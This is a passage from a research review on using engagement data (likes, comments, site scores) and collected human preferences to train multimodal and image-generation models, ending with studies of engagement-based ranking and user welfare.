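The researchers started from LLaMA-Vid, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They gave it an image or video, a transcript of any speech, and details such as the channel and posting time. The model had to produce a description of each scene, the number of likes or views, and the top five comments. For a foggy photograph of a lighthouse, the output might include "a lighthouse in grey mist", "3,200 upvotes" and the comment "Looks like the cover of a horror novel".

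Another model, LLaVA-13B, supplied most of the scene descriptions. The researchers mixed these examples with LLaMA-Vid's original training data, mainly questions and answers about images and videos.

Any gain could have come from the extra pictures or the scene descriptions. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained a control model, Ad-LLaVA, on the same media and descriptions but without the likes and comments. The table gives accuracy in percent, with no training on the individual tasks:

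| Task | LLaMA-Vid | Ad-LLaVA | Behavior-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in television clips (CAER) | 27.2 | 27.3 | 51.0 |
| Emotions in abstract paintings | 43.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| Emotions in varied images (EmoSet) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 |
| Topics of video advertisements | 42.7 | 51.2 | 60.1 |
| Questions about short videos (MSRVTT-QA) | 58.9 | 59.0 | 59.2 |

The reactions clearly helped with emotions but hardly at all with questions about what happens in a video, probably because commenters often write about how something made them feel and seldom describe the events on screen.

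Ad-LLaVA, the control model trained without reactions, performs much like LLaMA-Vid on emotions but not on advertisements, although Singh and colleagues say the two models perform similarly. On advertisement topics, Ad-LLaVA made about half of Behavior-LLaVA's gain over LLaMA-Vid. After training to identify the reason an advertisement gives for doing what it asks, LLaMA-Vid scored 45.7%, Ad-LLaVA 78.2% and Behavior-LLaVA 81.7%, so about 90% of the improvement came without reactions.

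Task-specific training also reduced Behavior-LLaVA's lead over LLaMA-Vid on television clips, from 24 points to less than 4 (79.3% against 75.6%). Reaction data may therefore be most useful when a developer has no labelled examples for a task. Even with this data, Behavior-LLaVA scored well below a stronger general model. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored 79.2% on EmoSet without task-specific training, compared with Behavior-LLaVA's 50.4%.

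### Likes compared with the words of comments

Singh and colleagues also trained separate versions, each on one kind of data. For comparison, they trained two versions on 10,000 images with records of where people looked, and the better one's results appear below. Judging by matching scores elsewhere in the paper, the television-clip results were measured after task-specific training and the EmoSet results without it.

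| Extra training data | Video questions | Emotions in television clips | Emotions in varied images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 75.6 | 45.2 |
| Likes and views | 58.2 | 76.2 | 47.1 |
| Where people look | 57.9 | 76.4 | 48.0 |
| Titles | 58.4 | 78.1 | 48.1 |
| Comments | 59.0 | 79.1 | 49.6 |
| All reactions and titles | 59.2 | 79.3 | 50.4 |

Comments alone produced 3.5 of the 3.7 points gained on television clips and 4.4 of the 5.2 gained on varied images. Likes and views alone produced 0.6 and 1.9 points. Learning to predict likes added almost nothing on the television clips, where Ad-LLaVA, which was trained without reactions, scored 76.1%. On EmoSet, the version trained on likes scored nearly 3 points higher than Ad-LLaVA, which suggests that like counts contain some information about emotion.

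Training on titles alone or likes alone slightly lowered the score on video questions. On both emotion tasks, titles helped more than likes, even though the poster writes the title before anyone has voted, so it isn't a reaction. Much of the benefit may therefore come from text that people write about pictures, whether or not it records a reaction. A control model trained on human-written descriptions about as long as the comments would have helped to test this.

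A like count contains less information for a model than a comment does. A video could get ten thousand likes because it is funny, sad or cute, while the comment "I cried when the dog came home" describes both the event and the feeling. Training only on comments raised the model's R² for likes and views from −0.1 to 0.19, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Training on likes hardly improved the prediction of comments.

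Likes could still have helped indirectly, because the researchers used them to choose which comments to include. A popular comment may describe a video better than a random one, or it may just have been posted early. The experiment didn't include a version trained on random comments, so it can't show how much this selection mattered.

Other signals can be more informative than a like count. YouTube's replay graphs, for example, show which parts of a video people watch again, while a like applies to the whole video. Adding replay graphs raised Behavior-LLaVA's score for finding a described moment in a video from 33.1 to 35.2.

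### How free the lunch is

The "free-lunch" claim is fair in that the researchers paid nobody to label the data, but they still had to discard most of what they collected, generate hundreds of thousands of scene descriptions and train a large model on the result. The filtering was worth the effort, since unfiltered data gave a smaller improvement.

GPT-4V rated Behavior-LLaVA's image descriptions as more detailed and better written than LLaMA-Vid's, but slightly less correct (7.3 compared with 7.4). The difference in correctness may be noise, although training a model to write YouTube comments could plausibly make it embellish more.

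Models that predicted engagement better did not always do better on other tasks. In tests of how to mix reaction data with ordinary training data, the run that best predicted both likes and comments raised accuracy on six other tasks by 5.5% on average. The researchers' final mixture predicted reactions less well but raised accuracy by 12.6%, so a developer who selected models by how well they predicted likes would not have chosen it.

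Behavior-LLaVA is therefore good evidence for training on comments but weak evidence for training on like counts. All its experiments used one base model, which was well behind the best models even then. Newer models may already have learned much of this from comments in their training data, so further training on comments may help them less.

### Scores as words in a caption

Developers of anime image generators use engagement to label training pictures by quality. Many of them train on pictures from Danbooru, a site where users upload illustrations, describe them with detailed tags and vote on them. The developers convert each picture's score into another tag, such as "best quality" or "worst quality", and add it to the picture's training caption.

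*Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) puts the tags in a fixed order: the number of people, the characters, the content rating, general tags, the artist, the quality tag and the year. Users of the finished generator can then put "masterpiece" in the prompt or "worst quality" in the negative prompt.

If the generator has learned its training data perfectly, the effect of a quality tag follows from Bayes' rule:

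P(image | prompt, tag) ∝ P(image | prompt) × P(tag | image, prompt)

Suppose 30% of the pictures that fit a prompt are polished paintings and 70% are rough sketches. If 25% of the paintings and 5% of the sketches have the tag "best quality", adding the tag to the prompt raises the share of paintings from 30% to 68%. Without the tag, the generator still makes both kinds in their original proportions.

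### How site scores become percentiles

The simplest rule would use a fixed cutoff, such as calling every picture with a score above 150 a masterpiece. But a score of 20 might have been exceptional on a small site in 2010 and ordinary ten years later. Developers therefore rank the pictures and assign tags by percentile. Each developer divides the ranking differently:

| Tag | Illustrious | Animagine XL 3.1 | NoobAI |
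|---|---|---|---|
| Masterpiece | Top 8% | Top 5% | Top 5% |
| Best quality | Next 10% | Next 10% | Next 10% |
| Worst quality | Bottom 8% | Bottom 10% | Bottom 30% |

Putting "worst quality" in a negative prompt steers Illustrious away from a small group of failures, but NoobAI away from nearly a third of its training pictures.

Park and colleagues found that scores varied over time and between content ratings, which run from general to explicit. They responded by using a moving window to rank each picture against others from around the same time. This resembles the ranking of company tweets within each account, but it compares posts from the same period instead of the same author.

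Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 3.1* uses both scores and content ratings to balance its quality tags. If explicit pictures typically score three times as high as others, a single ranking would give them most of the "masterpiece" tags, and prompting for a masterpiece would be more likely to produce an explicit picture. Ranking each content category separately prevents this. The lab describes no correction for a picture's age, but the captions include tags for the period, which may help the generator separate old styles from low scores.

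NoobAI needs a further correction because it combines Danbooru with e621, a site for art of animal characters. Laxhar Lab's *noobai XL 1.0* describes normalizing popularity by source and content rating, then applying a decay based on date. The stated aim was for the tags to follow users' preferences in recent years, so the decay presumably lowers the rank of older pictures. A picture that beat 96% of its contemporaries in 2010 could be a masterpiece under Illustrious's rule but get a lower tag under NoobAI's. NoobAI's "masterpiece" tag is therefore partly a measure of recency, which makes sense for following current taste but mixes fashion with quality.

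None of these developers mentions correcting for popular characters. If 8% of one character's pictures have the tag "masterpiece" and only 2% of another's do, adding the tag to a prompt that would otherwise produce the two equally often will make it produce the first 80% of the time. Naming the character in the prompt largely avoids this problem because it fixes which character appears. Artists' names in the captions could similarly account for some of the effect of a large following. The developers also do not describe any correction for how many people saw each picture or for luck in the first few votes.

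### Pony Diffusion's switch to hand ratings

Early versions of Pony Diffusion, a generator best known for cartoon animals, also used site scores. Its developer, AstraliteHeart, explained in *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* why later versions stopped. Users vote on content as well as quality, so explicit pictures and favorite characters get higher scores. Scores also depend on a picture's age and can't be compared between sites, since 100 might be average on one site and in the top 1% on another.

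Percentiles can correct for differences in age, site and content rating, but not for favoritism towards characters. AstraliteHeart instead used the scores only to find pictures of widely varying quality, then personally rated about 20,000 of them from 1 to 5. A small model learned to predict these ratings from each picture's CLIP vector and rated the rest of the collection. The best pictures received the tag "score_9", the next group "score_8", and so on.

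Using AstraliteHeart's own ratings removes the effects of voting, but replaces the taste of thousands of users with that of one person. A single rater can have favorite characters, and 20,000 ratings may include too few examples of a rare style for the model to judge it properly.

In the sixth version, AstraliteHeart gave the best pictures six tags, from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up", so that users could ask for everything above a certain level. Because those tags always appeared together on the best pictures, the generator learned to associate good images with the entire series. Users then had to paste all six tags into their prompts, and attempts to switch to shorter tags during training had less effect.

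In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart planned to fix the tags and collect ratings in an arena-like format, and to postpone direct preference optimization until simpler methods had provided a strong baseline.

Other developers have kept site scores and added separate measures of appearance. Alongside its score-based tags, Animagine XL 3.1 has tags such as "very aesthetic" that come from an image classifier trained on anime, so a user can ask for an attractive picture without asking for a popular one. Park and colleagues also introduced aesthetic scores in later training. Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 4.0* (2025) has separate "quality" and "score" tags. Its developers say the score tags have the stronger effect, but they do not explain how they calculated either set.

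These reports show that the tags change a generator's output, but they offer little evidence that site scores make good tags. Animagine XL 4.0's developers show sample images made with tags for high and low quality. Park and colleagues collected people's votes on Illustrious and its competitors, but those models differ in much more than their tags. A better test would be to train two copies of one generator, one with tags based on site scores and one with randomly assigned tags, and ask people to compare their images.

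### Leaving the tag out

Fine-tuning on a reward changes the generator's response to every prompt. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

new P(image | prompt) ∝ original P(image | prompt) × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β means stronger pressure towards high rewards. The reward is now part of the generator's weights, and the user has no word to delete from the prompt. If the reward model overrates glossy faces, even a request for a plain sketch may come back glossy. Undoing this requires the original weights, or a separate add-on that the developer trained and the user can turn down.

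With quality tags, the generator trains on both good and bad images, with labels that distinguish them. A user who wants a crude drawing can leave out "masterpiece" or ask for low quality. Park and colleagues removed relatively few low-quality pictures from their data for a similar reason, and their model, Illustrious, can still imitate drawings made in a basic paint program.

For quality tags to work well, the generator also needs to train on captions without them, so that it can handle prompts that lack them. In later versions of Illustrious, Park and colleagues randomly shortened many captions during training, some to only four tags. They always kept certain tags, particularly those for provocative content, because the generator could otherwise learn to produce such content without being asked.

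A tag could still turn a mild preference among voters into a nearly uniform style, because image generators normally use guidance, a setting that exaggerates the difference a prompt makes. In an idealized version, a guidance value of 5 raises the tag's factor in Bayes' rule to the fifth power. The paintings in the earlier example were five times as likely as the sketches to have the tag, so the factor becomes 3,125, and over 99.9% of the images would be paintings. The developers of NoobAI and Animagine recommend values of about 5 to 7, though real generators follow this formula only loosely.

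In *Pony scoring system concerns*, a comment on a later model, the user shiboishi similarly argues that Pony-style score tags override artists' styles and produce a recognizable "slop" look. Shiboishi doesn't see leaving the tags out as a real solution, because they also improve anatomy and composition. This is one person's experience, but AstraliteHeart also acknowledges that the tags have some bias and suggests trying without them when using add-ons for a particular style.

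A user also can't undo a preference that was used to select the generator's training pictures. AstraliteHeart narrowed about 10 million pictures to 2.6 million for Pony Diffusion's sixth version, partly by using the model trained on those personal ratings. The score tags go down only to 4, because training on worse pictures would have cost much more. Leaving "score_9" out of a prompt therefore produces a picture typical of a collection already shaped by one person's taste.

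## How engagement compares with collected human preferences

AstraliteHeart stopped using site votes and personally rated about 20,000 pictures. Most developers of image generators instead ask many people to choose between two images. The images appear together, so neither gets more exposure, and raters don't see an author's name or a vote count. Preference data therefore avoids most of the confounders that affect likes, but the choices still depend on who the raters are, which images they compare and the instructions they get.

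### Three early preference sets

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that generates images from users' prompts. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one. This repeats until the user changes the prompt. The researchers recruited users through social media and banned those who made choices unreasonably quickly. They collected 968,965 choices from 6,394 users.

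Pick-a-Pic's users were unpaid and wanted the images, which makes it the closest of the early preference datasets to engagement data. But each user judged images generated from their own prompts, whereas someone who likes a post is usually reacting to a stranger's image.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a labelling company and gave them prompts written by other people, each with four to nine images. The annotators rated every image on how well it matched the prompt, how free it was of defects such as distorted limbs, and whether it was harmless. They then ranked the images, following written guidance on what to do when these qualities conflicted.

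The first Human Preference Score dataset recorded which image Discord users picked as best for a prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the second dataset, HPD v2, which used 50 hired labellers and 7 quality checkers. The labellers ranked images by overall preference, which could include visual appeal and how well the image matched the prompt.

The advertised size of HPD v2, 798,090 choices, overstates the number of separate judgements. In the training set, one person ranked each group of four images. Each ranking gives six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 choices. The test set adds 153,000 choices from 4,000 longer rankings. One careless ranking can therefore produce several wrong labels.

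### How often people agree

In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators preferred the same image in 65.3% of pairs. The researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time.

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If people split about 78 to 22 on every pair, two random annotators would agree about 65% of the time, and a perfect model, which always picks the majority's favourite, would match a random annotator 78% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two annotators would still agree about 65% of the time, but the perfect model would match a random annotator only 65% of the time. For real annotators who agree about 65% of the time, the limit lies between 65% and 78%.

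In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to reason before choosing, and it reached 67.4% on ImageReward's test set. There may be little left to learn from this set, even though that score sounds low.

Agreement also depends on how different the images are. In HPD v2's test set, people agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% for images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. High accuracy can therefore mean that the pairs were easy to judge.

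Agreement also depends on the instructions annotators receive. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators checked whether images contained the objects, colours, counts and positions specified in a prompt, and were told not to favour an image for being beautiful or realistic unless the prompt required it. Their agreement averaged 0.68 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a two-way choice, the 65.3% agreement in ImageReward corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the researchers built the newer pairs so that one image was clearly correct. Still, people should find it easier to agree on whether a picture contains three red cups than on which picture they prefer.

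Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to guess which image the original user had chosen. The guessers scored 68.0%, while PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored 70.5%. Random guessing scored 56.8% because the scoring gave half a point when either the guess or the true answer was a tie. The researchers call PickScore's result superhuman, but the test had only 500 examples, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The guessers also didn't know what the user had hoped to see when writing the prompt.

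### Larger sets and public votes

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. To take part, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair on beauty, coherence and match with the prompt. For training, the researchers kept pairs for which their measure of confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%.

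HPDv3 also draws on 331,955 images collected from the Discord server of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, along with users' own selections among the images made from the same prompt. The dataset combines paid judgements with choices that people made while using a product.

The HPSv3 reward model predicts a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of a single number, so it can represent uncertainty about a pair that could go either way. Compared with the usual pairwise loss, this raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%, but on HPDv3 only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The same approach might help with noisy likes.

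Collections of public votes have also grown. In an arena, a visitor writes a prompt, compares the results from two unnamed models and votes for one. The reward model trained on Arena votes used about 5 million of them, from 2025 and 2026. Gambashidze and colleagues tested their models on 1.2 million votes that the company Rapidata had collected on images from newer generators, such as Flux and DALL·E 3. Many people voted on each pair, so the researchers could separate clear preferences from near-ties.

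Other recent work tries to model disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) groups Pick-a-Pic choices by user and predicts the later choices of the 631 people who contributed the most pairs. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collected 70,000 ratings of 5,000 images, an average of 14 per image. It varied style separately from subject, which helps to tell whether a person who dislikes a watercolour of a dog dislikes watercolours or dogs.

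### Biases in preference data

Preference sets reflect the habits of the people who write the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 15% of prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection used for several of these sets, named the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned the art site ArtStation. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts to remove such style words. They also found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the effect of this repetition by giving less weight to examples from common prompts.

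Preference sets also become outdated quickly. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, whose 851,293 pairs come from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other generators of that period. Gambashidze and colleagues found that a model trained to give absolute scores on ImageReward's data gave most newer images the top score, so its scores hardly distinguished between them.

Optimizing for some preferences can exaggerate them. PickScore sometimes chose a more attractive image over one that followed the prompt better. When Ma and colleagues used it to select and refine images over several rounds, the resulting images had oversaturated colours and matched their prompts poorly.

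Removing disagreement makes the labels cleaner but hides real differences in taste. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared outputs under written criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid and a further 15% because the preferences conflicted, so the remaining examples suggest more agreement than there was.

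The labels also don't always come from people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, point out that many preference datasets of written answers about images rely on a commercial model's judgement. Such a judge can favour an answer because of its position in a list. If the preferred answers mostly come from one strong model, a reward model may also learn to recognize that model's writing style. Zhang and colleagues had one model write all the answers to a given question, then kept only pairs that were ranked the same way whether the two answers were scored together or separately.

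Because of these differences, reward models transfer imperfectly even between preference sets. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent. The Picsart figures come from Isajanyan and colleagues, and the rest from Ma and colleagues.

| Reward model | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | Picsart remixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 62.6 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 60.5 |
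| HPS v2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 59.4 |

PickScore did about as well on Picsart remixes as on ImageReward's paid rankings. This shows that a score in the low sixties is normal when a model is tested on another group's choices, even if that group was also asked to choose. It doesn't prove that remixes and rankings are equally close to Pick-a-Pic users' taste, because the sets differ in difficulty.

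### A correlation of 0.07 and an accuracy of 62.6%

PickScore did much worse on company tweets, where Khurana and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between its scores and likes. To compare this with its accuracy on Picsart, we need to express both results in the same units. If a model's scores and the likes both follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the probability that the model picks the more popular of two random posts is

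P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%.

| Reward model | Correlation with likes on tweets | Equivalent accuracy | Accuracy on Picsart | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.07 | 52% | 62.6% | 0.39 |
| ImageReward | 0.03 | 51% | 60.5% | 0.32 |

The gap remains large after conversion, but most Picsart pairs consist of a heavily remixed image and one with no remixes. This extreme contrast makes a weak relationship look stronger.

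Suppose that popularity follows a bell curve and that each pair contains one image from the top 1% and one from the bottom half. The two groups' average popularity would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations. A model would need a correlation of only about 0.13 with popularity to pick the more popular image 62.6% of the time. On random pairs, the same model would be right 54% of the time. This is only an illustration, because remix counts don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that 0.39 greatly overstates how well PickScore predicts popularity in general.

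The tweet test was also harder because it compared unrelated posts. PickScore was trained only on pairs of images made from the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every image from one prompt would not change its training loss, so training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A photograph of a handbag could score higher than one of an aeroplane just because of its caption.

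If such differences between captions made up three quarters of the variation in PickScore's scores and were unrelated to likes, they would halve its correlation with likes, for example from 0.13 to about 0.07. Nobody has measured this share for the tweets, but the example shows that the two results can be compatible even if PickScore scores images equally well in both cases.

A fairer comparison would use pairs of similar images from one company. Khurana and colleagues show some pairs in which PickScore and other models gave the higher score to the image with fewer likes, but too few to estimate how often this happens. Isajanyan and colleagues could test PickScore on Picsart images with moderately different numbers of remixes.

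### Why likes and choices disagree

Noise in likes lowers every model's correlation, but it can't explain most of PickScore's poor result. Even without the company or date as inputs, EngageNet reached a correlation of 0.45 with the same kind of likes, so likes are much more predictable than PickScore's result suggests.

Missing context is another cause, since EngageNet did better when its input included the company and date. A picture of a pumpkin drink may do well in October and badly in March, but a reward model given only the picture and a description has to score it the same in both months.

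Engagement and collected preferences also come from different people. Khurana and colleagues argue that PickScore, the Human Preference Score and ImageReward reflect the taste of image creators, whereas likes come from viewers. This is reasonable for PickScore, which was trained on people's judgments of images generated from their own prompts. It fits ImageReward less well, because hired annotators ranked those images. ImageReward's correlation with likes was even lower, so the difference between creators and viewers can't fully explain the low correlations.

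Annotators and community members may also use different criteria. ImageReward's annotators considered defects and whether an image followed its prompt. A follower may like a brand's tweet because of a discount, a joke or an attachment to the brand. Someone remixing a Picsart image wants material for a new picture, and might not choose the same image in a preference test.

Researchers could separate these causes by showing a company's followers pairs of its past images and asking which they prefer. One group would see only the images, and another would see the complete tweets with their dates. Any difference between the two groups' choices would measure the effect of context. If the second group's choices still differed from the likes, the remaining possible causes would be noise, unequal exposure and the difference between preferring an image and wanting to like it.

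### Beautiful photographs with few favourites

Schifanella, Redi and Aiello (2015), in *An Image is Worth More than a Thousand Favorites*, collected ratings for Flickr photographs whose popularity they already knew. At least five people rated the beauty of each of 10,800 photographs from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (exceptional). Raters were to ignore the appeal of the subject, so a fine photograph of a spider should still get a high rating.

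The correlation between average beauty and the number of favourites was 0.43. In random pairs, assuming normal distributions, the more popular photograph would also be the more beautiful one about 65% of the time. But the researchers deliberately drew 60% of their sample from the roughly 2% of Flickr photographs with more than five favourites. The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary sample, for the same reason that extreme pairs make Picsart's task easier.

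Photographs with no favourites received mean ratings across the whole 1-to-5 scale. Many very popular ones were rated average or worse. Raters also tended to disagree more about popular photographs, perhaps because it is easier to agree that a picture is blurred than that it is exceptional.

Even if popular photographs are better on average, most beautiful photographs may be unpopular. In a hypothetical set of a million photographs, 980,000 have few favourites and 20,000 have more. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second are beautiful, there are 19,600 beautiful photographs with few favourites and 8,000 with more. Training a model to treat few favourites as a sign of poor quality would teach it the wrong thing about those 19,600 photographs.

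The researchers then trained a model on the beauty ratings and used it to search for good photographs among those with at most five favourites. In a new round of ratings, its top choices had the same median beauty rating as Flickr's most popular photographs, and their average was only 1.5% lower. It did worse on pictures of people, where the average was 7% lower, probably because its measures of colour and composition captured little of what makes a good portrait.

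Many of the overlooked photographs probably received little engagement because few people saw them. *Social Browsing on Flickr* found that the views and favourites of good photographers' images correlated most strongly with how many users listed the photographer as a contact. A talented photographer with few followers may therefore produce excellent pictures that hardly anyone sees.

Engagement data was still of some use for judging beauty. On unpopular photographs, the predictions of an existing model of Flickr view counts had correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 with the beauty ratings, depending on the subject. A model trained on ratings from a photography contest site reached only 0.11 to 0.27. The two models used different image features, so their training data may not explain the whole difference. But ratings from a different group of people are not necessarily a better guide than views.

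### Choosing a source, or using both

Preference data is usually better than engagement data for judging the image itself. Developers can ask people whether a hand looks right or whether a picture follows its prompt, and they can test a new generator before anyone has posted its images. They can also collect several judgements of the same pair to measure how much people disagree, which is impossible with a post that ran only once.

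Engagement data is better for predicting what a particular audience will do. Social Reward predicted remixes better than PickScore did, and some of that lead probably reflects what Picsart's members find useful. Likes and remixes can also follow changes in fashion without a new round of paid annotation. But the Picsart results suggest that these signals are a poor way to check whether a picture follows its prompt.

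Collecting engagement data and human preferences on the same images can show where each is misleading. A photograph with high ratings but few favourites may not have been seen by many people, while one with low ratings but many favourites may have a popular author or subject. *GuessTheKarma* collected both kinds of data for Reddit images.

Fewer studies have trained models on a mixture of engagement signals and collected preferences. HPDv3 comes closest, but its Midjourney labels record users' choices among images made from the same prompt, not an audience's reactions to posts. Ma and colleagues did not report results for a version of HPSv3 trained without the Midjourney data, so it is unclear how much those choices helped.

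Jin and colleagues' reward model suggests one way to combine the two sources. It receives a written criterion with the prompt and the two outputs, so the preferred output can change with the criterion. A developer could label remix pairs "which image will more members reuse?" and paid comparisons "which image follows the prompt better?" The model could then learn from both without treating them as the same judgement. The criterion would not correct for exposure, so the remix pairs would still need the precautions that Picsart took. To find out whether the remixes helped, the developer could train a second model on the paid comparisons alone and test both models on new paid comparisons.

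## Engagement and user welfare

A model trained on engagement data could reduce user welfare, meaning how well off people are, because people sometimes keep scrolling when they would rather have stopped. This could happen even if the platform corrected for exposure, luck and every other confounder, and knew exactly how strongly each picture would engage each user.

### A model of impulsive and considered choices

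*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of online platforms in which the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. The platform can still fail at this because it has data on what users do but not on how much they benefit. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, assuming the guests want more, when they may have eaten the chips without really wanting to.

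The model treats each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay.

The result depends on four numbers. An average picture is worth v to system 2 while system 2 is interested, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each picture, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Each picture appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

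A session then has two phases. System 2 is interested for 1/(1 − q) pictures on average and gains v − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) pictures on average. Each of these costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

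Take a feed of cat pictures with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Pictures viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that counts only pictures viewed cannot tell the last two feeds apart, but users benefit nine times as much from one as from the other. If p rises to 0.83, sessions reach ten pictures and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, system 2 expects a loss and the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

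Moreishness isn't always harmful, since a funnier picture may be both harder to leave and more worth seeing. Suppose each picture's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, sessions lengthen from 5 pictures to about 6, and the net benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5. At p = 0.9, sessions are 14 pictures long, but the net benefit has fallen to 0.5. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net benefit only up to the turning point, and session lengths don't show where that point is.

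These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that people know in advance whether a visit will be worth it. Someone who keeps misjudging this would come back even if the visits left them worse off. The model also describes session length rather than likes. Liking a picture takes a separate decision, so likes probably depend less on impulse than scrolling does, although a single tap doesn't take much thought either.

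### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

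The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
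| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the site with engagement-based ranking. Participants also said they slightly preferred the tweets selected by the algorithm overall, but for political tweets, they preferred the ones it had not selected.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

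However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference therefore gave people a calmer but more one-sided feed.

A platform with more tweets to choose from might avoid this. About half of the roughly twenty tweets came from the engagement-based ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. The same people also reported both their preferences and their feelings in one survey, and someone who dislikes a tweet may rate everything about it badly. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content gave similar results, so that tendency is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

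The study measured reactions to single tweets at one moment. Milli and colleagues note that a large experiment with ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months. Milli and colleagues' own results may also matter less for a forum like r/aww, because the largest effects were on political tweets and few cat pictures are political.

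### Six weeks without Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) measured people's mood over several weeks. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks.

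Longer deactivation improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

The Instagram result is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.016 before correction for the many outcomes in the wider study and 0.14 after, which is above the planned threshold of 0.05. An exploratory analysis suggests that women aged 18 to 24 account for most of the improvement.

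This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of engagement-based ranking, because people who left Instagram also lost their friends' pictures. They also spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, which may also have ranked posts by engagement. The experiment is evidence that Instagram was slightly worse for people's mood than the apps that replaced it, but weak evidence about whether a different ranking would have made Instagram better.

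### Chatbots trained for approval

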